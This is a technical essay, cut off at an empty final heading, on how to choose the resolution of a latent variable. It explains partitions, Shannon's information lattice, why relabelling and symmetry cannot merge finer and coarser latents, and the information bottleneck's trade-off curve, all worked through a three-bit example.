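# Choosing the resolution of a latent variable, and why relabelling and symmetry leave it open

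## Latent variables, partitions and levels of detail

A latent variable, or latent, is a variable that people do not observe directly but use to explain or summarise what they do observe. Intelligence is a latent used to explain test scores, and depression is one used to explain answers on a questionnaire. Two latents can account for the same observations but differ in resolution, meaning that one separates cases that the other groups together. For example, a clinic might sort its patients into depressed and not depressed, or place each of them on a sixty-point scale. The question of which description is right, if either is, comes up in psychology, statistics, physics, machine learning and almost anywhere else that people build models with latents.

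There is no single agreed definition of a latent. Bollen (2002), in *Latent Variables in Psychology and the Social Sciences*, reviews the main candidates. One view treats a latent as just a device for reducing many measurements to a few. Another, called local independence, defines it as whatever makes the observed variables independent of each other once its value is held fixed. For example, if a die has an unknown bias, a run of sixes makes another six more likely, but someone who already knows the bias learns nothing more about the next roll from the run. Bollen's own definition is looser than either. He calls a variable latent in a given sample if the sample has no values for it, so temperature was arguably a latent until accurate thermometers existed.

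The question of resolution arises under all of these definitions. Bollen considered whether depression is a continuum or people are simply depressed or not, and concluded that we cannot always tell from the data whether a latent is continuous or categorical. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, start from a more general form of this problem, which they trace to the philosopher W. V. Quine. Even if two agents make exactly the same predictions about everything they both observe, the latents in their models may be completely different, so good predictions alone do not determine which latents to use.

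### Partitions and sigma-algebras

Suppose, for simplicity, that the temperature of a room takes one of 32 whole-degree values, from 0 to 31, all equally likely. One record gives the degree. Another gives only "cold" for 0 to 15 and "hot" for 16 to 31. Each record divides the possible states into non-overlapping blocks, a division called a partition. The first record has 32 blocks of one state each, and the second has two blocks of 16.

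Any latent that can be computed from the state partitions the set of states, putting two states in the same block if the latent has the same value for both. If the latent has some randomness of its own, this works only after we enlarge the set of states to include that randomness. A coarse-graining is a many-to-one map from states to fewer, broader states, like the map from degrees to hot and cold. The word is also used for the resulting description. A level is one coarse-graining of a system, used as its description.

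A second way to specify what a latent contains is to list the yes-or-no questions that its value settles. The hot-and-cold record settles "Is it hot?" and "Is it cold?", plus two trivial questions whose answers are always yes and always no, but it does not settle "Is it above 20 degrees?". The degree record settles all of the more than four billion yes-or-no questions about the 32 values. The collection of all the questions that a variable's value settles is its sigma-algebra. Yu and Varshney (2024), in *Semantic Compression with Information Lattice Learning*, compare a variable to a language and its sigma-algebra to everything that the language can describe.

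If the states are countable, each sigma-algebra corresponds to exactly one partition. For a continuum of states, such as temperature measured to unlimited precision, two different sigma-algebras can have the same smallest blocks, so the partition doesn't always determine the sigma-algebra. The sigma-algebra is therefore the general form, but partitions are enough for finite systems.

### Finer, coarser and the lattice

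One latent is finer than another if its value determines the other's value but not the reverse. The other latent is then coarser. For example, the temperature in degrees determines whether the room is hot, but knowing that the room is hot leaves sixteen possible degrees. *A Group Theoretic Model for Information* (Li and Chong, 2007) defines this relation in terms of partitions, where every block of the finer partition lies inside some block of the coarser one.

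In many pairs of partitions, each captures details that the other leaves out, so neither is finer. Yu and Varshney use the example of a set of polygons, which one can sort by number of sides or by whether they are convex. A pentagon may or may not be convex, and a convex polygon can have any number of sides from three up.

Three states, 1, 2 and 3, have five partitions:

```
               1 | 2 | 3
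             /     |     \
      12 | 3    13 | 2    23 | 1
             \     |     /
                  123
```

The finest partition is at the top and the coarsest, which lumps everything together, is at the bottom. The three in the middle are not comparable with each other. This ordering is a lattice, meaning that any two elements have a least element above both and a greatest element below both. For 12 | 3 and 13 | 2, the least element above is the top, because anyone who knows both facts knows the exact state. The greatest element below is the bottom, because the two share no non-trivial fact. Claude Shannon's information lattice orders information in this way. Authors differ on the direction of the ordering. Li and Chong count finer as greater, while Jansma and Hoel (2025), in *Engineering Emergence*, draw their lattices with the coarse end at the top.

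The number of partitions grows faster than any exponential as the number of states increases. Two states have 2 partitions, three have 5, four have 15, five have 52 and eight have 4,140 (these are the Bell numbers). Five partitions are easy to inspect, but the room with 32 temperatures has more than 10^26. Jansma and Hoel point out that picking a partition at random usually produces junk, like averaging over random pieces of different transistors and calling the result a component of the computer. Most of the 10^26 partitions are therefore not serious competitors, but we still have to say what makes the others serious.

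### Entropy and mutual information

Two quantities put numbers on detail. The entropy of a variable, H, measures how uncertain its value is, in bits:

H = −Σ p log₂ p,

where the sum runs over the values and p is the probability of each. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. The degree record has 5 bits, because 32 equally likely values take five well-chosen yes-or-no questions to narrow down to one, and the hot-and-cold record has 1 bit. A variable with N values has at most log₂ N bits, and it reaches that maximum only if all the values are equally likely. A finer latent never has less entropy than a coarser one.

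Two latent variables can have the same entropy but capture different details, because entropy measures only how much detail a variable has. Li and Chong give an example with four equally likely outcomes, a, b, c and d. One variable groups a with b and c with d, and another groups a with c and b with d. Each has an entropy of 1 bit, but knowing the value of one doesn't help in guessing the other.

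Mutual information is the number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y),

where H(X|Y) is the uncertainty about X that remains, on average, once Y is known. Learning that the room is hot cuts the uncertainty about the degree from 5 bits to 4, so the two records share 1 bit. Now suppose that somebody opens the window whenever the room is hot, and only then. The degree record has 5 bits of entropy but only 1 bit of information about the window, and the hot-and-cold record has that same 1 bit. For predicting the window the other four bits are dead weight. For somebody calibrating the boiler they may be the whole point.

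### Relabelling

A relabelling is an invertible renaming of a latent's values, so it neither loses nor adds information. For example, the degree record can be converted from Celsius to Fahrenheit and back, and "hot" and "cold" can be written as 1 and 0, or as 0 and 1. Li and Chong compare relabelling to translating a message faithfully from English into German. They show that two variables with finitely many values are relabellings of each other exactly when they have the same sigma-algebra, which for such variables means the same partition. *An Information Theoretic Condition for Perfect Reconstruction* (2024) proves that relabelling also leaves entropy and mutual information unchanged.

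People who compare latents first discard differences of labelling, because the data could never settle them. Lee and Gu (2025), in *On Theoretical Identifiability of Discrete Latent Causal Graphical Models*, work with cases such as a school test, where the answers are visible and the latents record whether a pupil has mastered addition, multiplication and so on. Swapping the meanings of 0 and 1 for one skill, and adjusting the rest of the model to match, leaves the probabilities of all the test answers unchanged. So does swapping the names of two skills. Lee and Gu class these as trivial ambiguities and count a model as recovered if it is right up to them.

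For latents with several coordinates, *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026) describes the cleanest kind of success as a match between each learned coordinate and one true coordinate, up to their order and an invertible transformation of each. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) explains that a neural network computes the same function if the neurons within a layer are reordered and the weights on either side are reordered to match. Anyone who compared two networks neuron by neuron, in order, would therefore find differences that have no effect on what the networks compute.

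A symmetry quotient treats objects as the same if a transformation in a chosen group turns one into the other. A group is a set of reversible transformations that includes every combination of its members and the inverse of each. Researchers disagree about how large the group should be. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) describes researchers who want to ignore every invertible linear transformation of a network's internal representation, because the next layer could undo it. Their critics would ignore only orthogonal transformations (rotations and reflections). They object that the larger group makes all full-rank representations equivalent once a representation has more dimensions than there are inputs, and that training is itself sensitive to linear transformations.

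Resolution is a separate matter, and researchers often settle it by assumption. Lee and Gu assume that every latent has exactly two values. They note that other work on discrete latents without this assumption needs extra conditions to deal with latents that merge or split. The assumption is reasonable for a skill that a pupil either has or lacks, but it means that researchers fix the number of levels of mastery before any pupil takes the test.

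### The three-bit example

A system with eight states can be worked through by hand and still offers a meaningful choice of level. Let X consist of three independent fair bits, b1, b2 and b3. All eight states are equally likely, so X has an entropy of 3 bits. Let Y be a later reading of the same bits. Before that reading, b1 flips with probability 0.01, b2 with probability 0.11 and b3 with probability 0.30, independently of one another.

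How much does each bit of X reveal about Y? Take b1. Its counterpart in Y is also a fair bit, so without b1 there is 1 bit of uncertainty about it. With b1, the only open question is whether a flip occurred, and the uncertainty about that is the entropy of a coin that lands "flip" with probability p:

h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1−p) log₂ (1−p).

The information that a bit carries about Y is therefore 1 − h(p).

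| Bit | Flip probability p | Uncertainty left, h(p) | Information about Y, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| b1 | 0.01 | 0.081 | 0.919 |
| b2 | 0.11 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| b3 | 0.30 | 0.881 | 0.119 |

The bits and their flips are all independent, so the amounts add up to 1.538 bits. No latent computed from X can carry more information about Y than that.

Three candidate latents stand out:

| Latent | Blocks | Entropy, in bits | Information about Y, in bits |
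|---|---|---|---|
| "b1" | 2 blocks of four states | 1 | 0.919 |
| "b1 and b2" | 4 blocks of two states | 2 | 1.419 |
| "all three" | 8 blocks of one state | 3 | 1.538 |

Each of these three partitions is finer than the one above it in the table. Eight states have 4,140 partitions in total, and some of the others are sensible too. For instance, "b2 alone" has the same entropy as "b1", is neither finer nor coarser than it, and carries less information about Y.

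The example can also be read as one step of a repeating process, in which Y becomes the new X and the same flips may happen again. The bits stay fair, so the figures in both tables hold at every step. Over a long run, b1 flips about once in a hundred steps, b2 about once in nine and b3 about once in three. On this reading, the candidates are levels of a changing system, and "b1" is the part that changes most slowly.

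A description that keeps only b1 has 60% of the available information about Y, and adding b2 brings that to 92%. The third bit takes as much storage as the first but adds only 0.119 bits of information. The information bottleneck, a method for compressing one variable while preserving information about another, makes this trade-off explicit, but someone must first choose how to weigh compression against information about Y. The level of detail to use therefore depends on the modeller's priorities. A modeller who values even small gains in information will keep all three bits, while one who is short of memory will probably stop at b1, or perhaps at b2.

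## Why no relabelling turns a finer latent into a coarser one

Claude Shannon introduced entropy in 1948 as a measure of information. Unrelated variables can have the same entropy, however, so entropy doesn't identify the information it measures. Shannon addressed this in 1953, in a short article that is still not widely known. As Li and Chong quote him, the information in a process is whatever it has in common with every process obtainable from it by "reversible encoding operations". The information is therefore a class of variables, and each member of the class represents it equally well.

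Shannon left out the proofs. *An Information Theoretic Condition for Perfect Reconstruction* supplies them for variables with finitely many values. Two variables belong to the same class if they are relabellings of each other, ignoring outcomes of probability zero. One class ranks at or above another if its variables determine the other's. Two classes that each rank at or above the other are the same class.

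Let F be a latent and C a coarser one. If some relabelling turned F into C, its inverse would recover F from C, so C would not be coarser. For example, translating 23 degrees into "hot" is not a relabelling, because "hot" covers other temperatures too and we can't recover 23 degrees from it.

### Shannon's lattice

Once we treat recodings as the same, we have a lattice containing all the levels. The least element above two latents is the pair of them. To find the greatest element below them, which Shannon called their common information, we start from one value of the first latent and list every value of the second that can occur with it. We then list every value of the first that can occur with any of those, and continue until nothing new turns up. The values on the list form one block, and we repeat the process with any values left over.

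In the three-bit example, one latent is "b1 and b2" and another is "b2 and b3". If b1 and b2 are both 0, the second latent can be 00 or 01. Those values can occur with 00 or 10 in the first latent, and repeating the process adds no new values. All of these values have b2 = 0, so the common information is b2.

Common information is much stricter than mutual information. The two readings X and Y in the example have 1.538 bits of mutual information but zero common information. Any reading can follow any other with some small probability, so the list grows until it includes every reading.

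The lattice also doesn't determine a unique latent for the detail that separates two levels. *An Information Theoretic Condition for Perfect Reconstruction* proves that some latent always supplies exactly what a coarser latent is missing, with no overlap between the two. But more than one latent can do this. To get from "b1" to "b1 and b2", we can add either b2 or a record of whether b1 and b2 agree.

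### The entropy proof

The argument from inverses covers renamings of a latent's values. An argument from entropy also covers symmetries of the system, meaning reversible rearrangements of the states that leave all the probabilities unchanged. Since C is a function of F, the pair (F, C) contains nothing beyond F, and so

H(F) = H(F, C) = H(C) + H(F|C).

If C is strictly coarser than F, knowing C at least sometimes leaves F uncertain, so H(F|C) > 0. Since H(F) = H(C) + H(F|C), it follows that H(F) > H(C) when H(C) is finite. For the temperature records, the sum is 5 = 1 + 4.

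A relabelling changes the names of the blocks, and a symmetry changes which states lie in them. Neither changes the block probabilities, and entropy depends only on those probabilities, so no relabelling, symmetry or combination of the two can turn F into C.

When the number of blocks is finite, there is an even simpler proof, because a coarser partition has fewer blocks and no reversible rearrangement changes their number. Entropy is useful when there are infinitely many blocks. For example, let F be the number of tosses of a fair coin up to and including the first head, and let C be F with the values 1 and 2 merged. Both latents have infinitely many blocks, so counting blocks doesn't distinguish them, but F has an entropy of 2 bits and C has only about 1.31 bits.

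### Counting the eight-state case

In the three-bit example, there are 8^8 = 16,777,216 ways to assign one of eight labels to each of the eight states. Most of these are duplicates. The partition "b1" has two blocks, so it appears 8 × 7 = 56 times, while "b1 and b2" has four and appears 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 = 1,680 times. Counting assignments that differ only by relabelling as one leaves the 4,140 partitions.

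The example also has eight symmetries, counting the one that changes nothing. Swapping 0 and 1 for b1 in both readings leaves all the joint probabilities of X and Y unchanged, as does doing this for b2, b3 or any combination of the three bits. There are no other symmetries, because the eight possible patterns of flips between the readings all have different probabilities. Swapping b1 with b2, for instance, would change the joint probabilities because one bit is more reliable than the other.

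Eight symmetries can link a partition to at most seven others, so at least 518 classes remain (4,140 / 8, rounded up). The exact number is higher because symmetries other than the identity leave many partitions unchanged. The number of classes equals the average number of partitions that a symmetry leaves unchanged. The identity leaves all 4,140 unchanged and each of the other seven symmetries leaves 164, so there are (4,140 + 7 × 164) / 8 = 661 classes.

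The symmetries put some partitions in the same class, such as the one that separates the state 000 from all other states and the one that separates 111. They never link "b1" to "b1 and b2", because swapping 0 and 1 for any bit only exchanges blocks within each of these partitions, which leaves each alone in its class.

Enlarging the group to all 40,320 rearrangements of the eight states, whether or not they preserve the joint probabilities, would leave 22 classes, one for each possible list of block sizes. "b1" and "b1 and b2" would still be in different classes, so the difference we were trying to remove would remain. We would also lose a difference that matters, because we would merge "b1", which carries 0.919 bits about Y, with "b3", which carries 0.119.

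### How identifiability theory sets resolution aside

Statisticians call a model identifiable if unlimited data would determine its parameters. In *Indeterminacy in Generative Models*, Xi and Bloem-Reddy (2023) study models in which a latent z, drawn from some distribution, passes through a generator function f, and noise then turns f(z) into an observation. Two versions of a model, with generators f_a and f_b, may produce the same distribution of observations. An indeterminacy transformation is a map A that converts the latents of the first version into those of the second, so that f_b(A(z)) = f_a(z).

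Xi and Bloem-Reddy prove that there is essentially only one such map for each pair of equivalent versions. It runs a latent forward through the first generator and backward through the second:

A(z) = f_b⁻¹(f_a(z)).

A model's indeterminacies are then the maps that we can build in this way from the generators the model allows and that turn one allowed latent distribution into another. In factor analysis, where the generator is linear and the latents have a fixed Gaussian distribution, the indeterminacies are rotations. In independent component analysis, where the latents are independent and non-Gaussian but their distributions are not fixed, they are reordering and rescaling.

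A generator can be run backward only if it is injective, meaning that different latents never give the same output. Xi and Bloem-Reddy assume that every generator is injective and that all the generators share one latent space and one set of possible outputs.

Suppose one model has 32 latent temperatures and another has only hot and cold. If both generators are injective, the first model has 32 possible outputs and the second has two, which violates the assumption of shared outputs. The first model could produce just two outputs, one for all the cold temperatures and one for all the hot ones, but then its generator would not be injective. The assumptions rule out every such pair, so the remaining indeterminacies are all invertible maps. Xi and Bloem-Reddy acknowledge that relaxing the assumptions would take "a substantially different theory".

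I don't want to overstate this as a criticism.

The assumption is standard in the field, and without it the problem of recovering the latent behind an observation has no definite answer. But it limits what a successful result means. The best possible result in this framework is strong identifiability, where the only indeterminacy is the identity map. The data then determine the exact latent behind each observation, but only within a latent space whose resolution the modeller chose beforehand.

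Syrota, Zainchkovskyy and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying metric structures of deep latent variable models*, make the same assumptions and add some smoothness conditions. They start from a problem with models of gene activity in cells, where two training runs on the same data find similar clusters of cells but place the clusters at different distances from each other. They measure distance along the surface formed by the generator's outputs, and prove that this distance is the same in all equivalent versions of a model. A biologist could use it to sort cells into types by grouping nearby cells, but would still have to decide how close cells must be to count as the same type. Syrota and colleagues also note that variational autoencoders, a popular kind of latent variable model, need not have injective generators, although their method worked well on such models in experiments.

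### Quotients of labels and quotients of states

A group of symmetries can act on the labels of a latent or on the states of the system, and people often confuse the two. *A Group-Theoretic Approach to Computational Abstraction* (Yu, Mineyev and Varshney, 2018) discusses both. It treats an abstraction as a partition and its labels as inessential. Its example is a classifier that calls every man a woman and every woman a man, which has still captured the concept of gender even though it gets every answer wrong.

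They then use symmetries of the objects to generate the partitions. Two objects go in the same block if some transformation in a chosen group carries one to the other. With translations and rotations, congruent polygons share a block. Adding changes of scale puts all similar polygons together, which gives fewer and larger blocks.

A quotient of labels leaves the level alone, while a quotient of states is itself a coarse-graining. Choosing the group therefore chooses the level. Suppose that we toss three exchangeable coins, meaning that the order of the coins makes no difference to the probabilities. If we treat all reorderings as the same, only the number of heads remains. If we allow only the first two coins to swap, we keep the number of heads among those two and the result of the third. For fair, independent coins the figures are:

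| Rearrangements allowed | Blocks | Entropy, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 3 |
| Swapping the first two coins | 6 | 2.5 |
| All reorderings of the coins | 4 | 1.81 |
| All rearrangements of the eight outcomes | 1 | 0 |

Using all the system's symmetries does not avoid the choice of resolution. All eight outcomes of three fair coins are equally likely, so every rearrangement of them preserves the probabilities, which gives the last row of the table. The same thing happens in the three-bit example. The eight symmetries leave 661 classes when they act on partitions, but when they act on states they carry every state to every other, so the quotient is a single block that contains no information.

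We can also get any partition of a finite set this way, by choosing the group of rearrangements that move states only within their blocks. Yu and colleagues get a hierarchy of partitions from the subgroups of a group, and researchers who study changing systems have also built hierarchies of levels from subgroups. To keep the hierarchy manageable, Yu and colleagues restrict the kinds of symmetry they consider. They choose the restrictions to make the algorithms practical, and accept that the choice is in general arbitrary.

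In factor analysis with two factors, the data determine the patients' scores only up to a rotation. This rotation moves all the patients together, so it preserves the distances and angles between them. It is easy to confuse with a quotient of states, which would treat two patients as the same whenever a rotation carries one patient's scores to the other's, and so would keep only each patient's distance from the centre.

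### An exception with infinite entropy

The entropy proof requires H(C) to be finite. When H(C) is infinite, a symmetry can turn a finer latent into a coarser one. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin once a day, with no first or last toss, and let a state be the complete history of tosses. Shifting the whole history by one day is reversible and, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to The Ergodic Hierarchy* explains, preserves all the probabilities, so it is a symmetry.

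The time shift, applied in one direction, turns the latent "all flips up to today" into "all flips up to yesterday", which is strictly coarser because it doesn't determine today's flip. Both have infinite entropy, so the equation in the proof becomes ∞ = ∞ + 1 and no longer distinguishes them. Repeating the shift gives an endless chain of ever coarser latents, all equivalent under the symmetry.

This coin sequence is the simplest example of a Kolmogorov automorphism. Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *K-system(2)* defines these as systems with a partition that behaves like the record of the past. Each step forward in time makes the partition strictly finer, all the steps together determine the complete history, and no non-trivial partition is coarser than every version of it. Such systems generate new information at a positive rate, which is 1 bit a day for the coin. If the past fully determined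 each new flip, today's record would add nothing to yesterday's and the exception would disappear. *Measure theory through dynamical eyes* (2012) accordingly notes that the partition into pasts is invariant only when the entropy is zero.

The exception, in which a symmetry makes a latent strictly coarser, is fairly narrow. A record of the last ten flips has 10 bits of entropy, and the shift carries it to a record of ten flips ending yesterday, which is neither finer nor coarser. A symmetry that returns to its starting point after finitely many applications can't produce the exception either, whatever the entropy, because each application would make the latent coarser still and it could never get back. Relabelling still can't turn yesterday's record into today's, since no renaming of yesterday's record reveals today's flip. Riess notes in *Lattice Theory of Information* that Shannon's lattice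 makes sense wherever conditional entropy is well defined. Given yesterday's record, today's has a conditional entropy of 1 bit, so the lattice still distinguishes them. Physicists meet a related exception in systems that look the same at every scale, where zooming out gives a coarser description of the same form.

### Noisy latents

So far each latent has been a function of the state, but many latents are noisy, like a thermometer that sometimes reads a degree too high. We could enlarge the set of states to include the noise, but then a thermometer that attached a random serial number to each reading would count as finer than the same thermometer without the numbers, even though the numbers are unrelated to the temperature.

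The statistician David Blackwell instead compared noisy variables by their usefulness. One variable is at least as informative about X as a second if a person who sees the first can do at least as well in every decision whose payoff depends on X. *The Blackwell relation defines no lattice* (Bertschinger and Rauh, 2014) restates his theorem that this holds exactly when one can imitate the second variable by adding noise to the first, which is called garbling. If tables κ and μ list the probabilities of the first and second variables' readings in each state of X, this means that μ = κλ for some table of noise probabilities λ.

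This order treats more things as the same than relabelling does. The random serial number makes no difference, because anyone can make one up. Even latents at different levels can be equivalent if we care only about a particular target. For example, the degree record and the hot-and-cold record are equally informative about the window that somebody opens whenever the room is hot. Someone with only the hot-and-cold record could pick a random degree from the correct half and predict the window just as well. The two records are no longer equivalent if the target is the exact temperature.

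The garbling order has less structure than Shannon's. If X has two possible states it is a lattice, but Bertschinger and Rauh show that for three or more states it is not. They give two instruments, with a row for each state and a column for each reading:

```
First instrument         Second instrument
1/3   2/3    0           2/3   1/3    0
 0    1/3   2/3           0    2/3   1/3
2/3    0    1/3          1/3    0    2/3
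```

We can plot each yes-or-no test that a user could run with an instrument as a point whose coordinates are the probabilities of "yes" in the three states. For any instrument, these points fill a solid shape whose faces are all symmetric about their centres. If the two instruments had a greatest common garbling, its shape would have to be the overlap of theirs. But the overlap has triangular faces, which are not symmetric about their centres, so no instrument has that shape. The two instruments have common garblings, but none is at least as informative as all the others.

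Comparisons between noisy latents can also depend on how many options the user has. Bertschinger and Rauh compare an instrument that half the time identifies which of three states is true, and otherwise reveals nothing, with one that always rules out a randomly chosen wrong state. The first is at least as good for every choice between two actions. But the second is better when the user has to name one of the three states, earning a point for a wrong state and losing five for the true one. With the second instrument, the user can always name the state it rules out, while with the first, the user has to guess half the time. Neither instrument is a garbling of the other, so neither is finer.

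### Quotients and selection rules

A quotient specifies which descriptions count as the same, while a selection rule takes a system and returns one level. A quotient could replace a selection rule only if it put all the levels in one class. The entropy proof rules this out for any finite system with more than one state of positive probability.

*Measure theory through dynamical eyes* describes a selection rule for systems that change over time, called the Pinsker partition. It is the finest partition whose finite coarse-grainings all generate new information at a rate of zero, so it picks out the perfectly predictable part of the system. For a system that generates no new information, it is the exact state, and for the endless coin sequence, it is the trivial partition. The time shift does not change this partition, so the rule still gives a definite answer where shifts link finer latents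 to coarser ones.

Symmetry restricts selection rules, sometimes severely. Suppose a rule takes only the joint probabilities of X and Y in the three-bit example and returns a single partition. The eight symmetries leave the probabilities unchanged, so they must also leave the rule's answer unchanged. Only 16 of the 4,140 partitions are unchanged by all eight symmetries: the trivial one, seven with two blocks, seven with four blocks and the exact state. The seven with two blocks are the three single bits and four parities, such as whether b1 and b2 agree.

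The 16 include "b1", "b1 and b2" and "all three". A rule for choosing between them has to use something on which they differ, such as how many bits they store or how much they reveal about Y.

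## The trade-off curve and its family of optimal latents

The information bottleneck weighs the bits that a latent stores against what it reveals about Y. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999) proposed it in *The information bottleneck method* to fix a problem in the theory of lossy compression. Lossy compression requires a measure of how bad each kind of error is, and the choice of measure determines which features survive. For speech, nobody can write down the right measure, because it depends on how the ear and brain process sound. But a second variable often shows what matters. A transcript has far less entropy than the sound wave, so someone who only wants the words can discard most of the recording. Someone who wants to recognise speakers would use the speaker's name instead and keep different features.

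Let X be the original variable, Y the variable we care about, and T the latent. We compute T from X, possibly adding some noise, without looking at Y. The method looks for the T that minimises

I(X;T) − β I(T;Y).

The first term, I(X;T), is the number of bits T keeps about X, and I(T;Y) is the number it gives about Y. The exchange rate β is how many bits about X we would store to gain one bit about Y. If T is a function of X, then I(X;T) is the entropy of T. If T is noisy, I(X;T) is smaller than the entropy, because the entropy that comes from noise isn't information about X.

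T gets all its information about Y through X, so it can never have more information about Y than about X. If β is below 1, the best T therefore keeps no information about X. As β grows without limit, the best T keeps all the information X has about Y.

In the three-bit example, suppose T must keep each bit whole or not at all. Keeping a bit uses 1 bit of storage and gains 1 − h(p) bits about Y, so it is worthwhile once β exceeds 1/(1 − h(p)). This threshold is 1.09 for b1, 2.0 for b2 and 8.4 for b3. A modeller with β = 1.5 would keep only b1, one with β = 5 would keep b1 and b2, and one with β = 10 would keep all three.

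### The equations and the algorithm

A noisy T can do better than this, because it can keep part of a bit. Tishby and colleagues show that the best T satisfies three equations:

```
p(t|x) = p(t) exp(−β D(x,t)) / Z(x)
p(t)   = Σ p(x) p(t|x),                  summing over x
p(y|t) = Σ p(y|x) p(t|x) p(x) / p(t),    summing over x
```

Here D(x,t) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p(y|x) log [p(y|x) / p(y|t)], summed over y with natural logarithms. It measures how much worse our predictions of Y become if we know only the latent's value t instead of the exact state x. Z(x) makes the probabilities for each state add up to 1. The top equation sends each state mostly to latent values that give similar predictions about Y, and favours values that are already common. Increasing β makes the assignment sharper. Tishby and colleagues derived this divergence from the objective rather than choosing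 it as their measure of error.

The equations are circular, because the assignments depend on the predictions p(y|t), which depend on the assignments. The algorithm starts from a guess, computes each line from the others, and repeats. Every step lowers the same quantity or leaves it unchanged, and that quantity can't fall below zero, so the procedure converges. But different starting guesses can lead to different solutions, some worse than others. Charvin, Catenacci Volpi and Polani (2023), in *Exact and Soft Successive Refinement of the Information Bottleneck*, found that raising β gradually from a low value sometimes led to an inferior solution. They got better results by starting with a complete copy of X at a very high β and then lowering β.

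We can follow the algorithm by hand for a single bit that flips with probability p. Suppose T has two values and matches the bit with probability (1 + ε)/2, where ε is small. T is then a very noisy copy. Putting this into the equations gives, after one round,

new ε ≈ β (1 − 2p)² × old ε.

A slight match therefore grows if β is above 1/(1 − 2p)² and fades if β is below it. At β = 1.5 the multiplier is 1.44 for b1, 0.91 for b2 and 0.24 for b3. If we start with a slight match to each bit, we end up with a good copy of b1 and no match to b2 or b3.

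| Bit | Enters at β, if noise is allowed | Enters at β, if kept whole |
|---|---|---|
| b1 | 1.04 | 1.09 |
| b2 | 1.64 | 2.0 |
| b3 | 6.25 | 8.4 |

Bits enter the latent earlier when noise is allowed because the first fraction of a bit gives the most information about Y per bit stored. A very noisy copy of b2 gives 0.61 bits about Y for each bit stored, while a perfect copy gives 0.50.

### The curve

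We can plot every possible latent as a point, with I(X;T) on the horizontal axis and I(T;Y) on the vertical axis. The upper edge of the region that these points fill is the trade-off curve. It shows the most information about Y that any latent can provide for a given amount of storage. The curve never bends upwards, and its slope at the optimum for a given β is 1/β. (Tishby and colleagues wrote that it leaves the origin with infinite slope, but the slope can't exceed 1, since I(T;Y) is never more than I(X;T).)

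Since the three bits are independent, the best latent consists of a separate noisy copy of each. Solving the equations at several exchange rates gives these points on the curve, with all amounts in bits:

| β | Kept about b1 | Kept about b2 | Kept about b3 | Total stored | Information about Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0.98 | 0 | 0 | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0 | 1.60 | 1.26 |
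| 4 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0 | 1.98 | 1.42 |
| 8 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.48 | 2.48 | 1.49 |

The partitions "b1" and "b1 and b2" lie slightly off the trade-off curve. Making a perfect copy of b1 very slightly noisy frees some storage, and using that storage for a little information about b2 gives slightly more information about Y. The gain is less than a thousandth of a bit, so both partitions are optimal for practical purposes.

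Every row of the table is the best possible latent for its value of β, and there is another for each β in between. The method doesn't determine which β to use. Tishby and colleagues write that "there is no single right solution for the tradeoff". Some researchers choose the level at a corner in the curve, but the objective doesn't imply that rule.

### Thresholds as phase transitions

The best latent changes abruptly in kind as β rises. When β passes 1.64, for example, the latent goes from containing nothing about b2 to containing a little. Physicists call such changes phase transitions, by analogy with water freezing at a definite temperature.

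The clearest case is the one where X and Y are jointly Gaussian. Chechik and co-authors solved it exactly, and Kline and Palmer (2021), in *Gaussian Information Bottleneck and the Non-Perturbative Renormalization Group*, restate the solution. We first choose coordinates for X that separate its relationship with Y into independent parts. The best T multiplies each coordinate by a weight and adds noise of a fixed size. Let s be the variance of a coordinate and λ the fraction of that variance that remains once we know Y. The weight is zero until β reaches 1/(1 − λ), and after that

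weight² = (β(1 − λ) − 1) / (λs).

The feature thus enters at a definite β, but its weight grows smoothly from zero. If a coordinate has correlation ρ with its counterpart in Y, then λ = 1 − ρ² and the threshold is 1/ρ². A bit that flips with probability p has a correlation of 1 − 2p with its later reading, so its threshold follows the same formula. Three Gaussian coordinates with correlations of 0.98, 0.78 and 0.40 would enter at the same values of β as b1, b2 and b3.

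Other distributions usually have no such formula, but the pattern is similar. *Learnability for the Information Bottleneck* (2019) shows that if the curve is smooth, the first threshold is one over its steepest slope. According to *Phase Transitions for the Information Bottleneck in Representation Learning* (Wu and Fischer, 2020), at each later threshold the latent adds the feature of X most correlated with Y among those it doesn't already contain. Wu and Fischer used this to predict when a network would begin to distinguish additional classes of handwritten digits as β rose.

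The restriction to new features matters in the three-bit example. The parity of b1 and b2 (whether they agree) has a correlation of 0.98 × 0.78 = 0.76 with its later value. On its own, it would enter the latent at 1.71, but no new feature enters there because the latent already contains some information about both bits by then.

*Relevance in the Renormalization Group and in Information Theory* (Gordon, Banerjee et al., 2020) relates the thresholds to symmetry between labels. Below the first threshold, the label T assigns does not depend on the state, so swapping two labels changes nothing. Each transition breaks some of this symmetry by giving labels different meanings. Which label gets which meaning is arbitrary, as with any relabelling, but each transition happens at a definite value of β.

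Once the modeller has chosen Y, the thresholds depend only on the joint distribution of X and Y. They divide the continuous family of latents into a few stages, with one feature, then two, then three. The modeller still has to decide at which stage to stop.

### The deterministic variant

Strouse and Schwab (2016) replace I(X;T) in the objective with the entropy H(T). This counts the latent's own noise as storage, so adding noise no longer reduces this term. The best T is then a hard partition, which is useful for someone who wants a definite cluster for each state. *The information bottleneck and geometric clustering* (2017) points out that the variant also has a form of model selection built in, since the best solution may leave some clusters empty when many are allowed. How many still depends on β.

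Among partitions that keep the leading bits, the thresholds for the three-bit example are again 1.09, 2.0 and 8.4. The best of these partitions now does not change between thresholds, so any β between 2.0 and 8.4 gives "b1 and b2". A modeller would need only a rough idea of β to choose a level.

Some partitions are never the unique optimum at any β. Suppose that T records b1, and records b2 only if b1 is 0. This partition has three blocks, stores 1.5 bits and gives 1.169 bits about Y, so it lies at the midpoint of the straight line between "b1" and "b1 and b2". It ties with both at β = 2.0, and at any other β one of them is better. The partition that records b2 only if b1 is 1 lies at the same point, although neither partition is finer than the other.

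### When Y is a function of X

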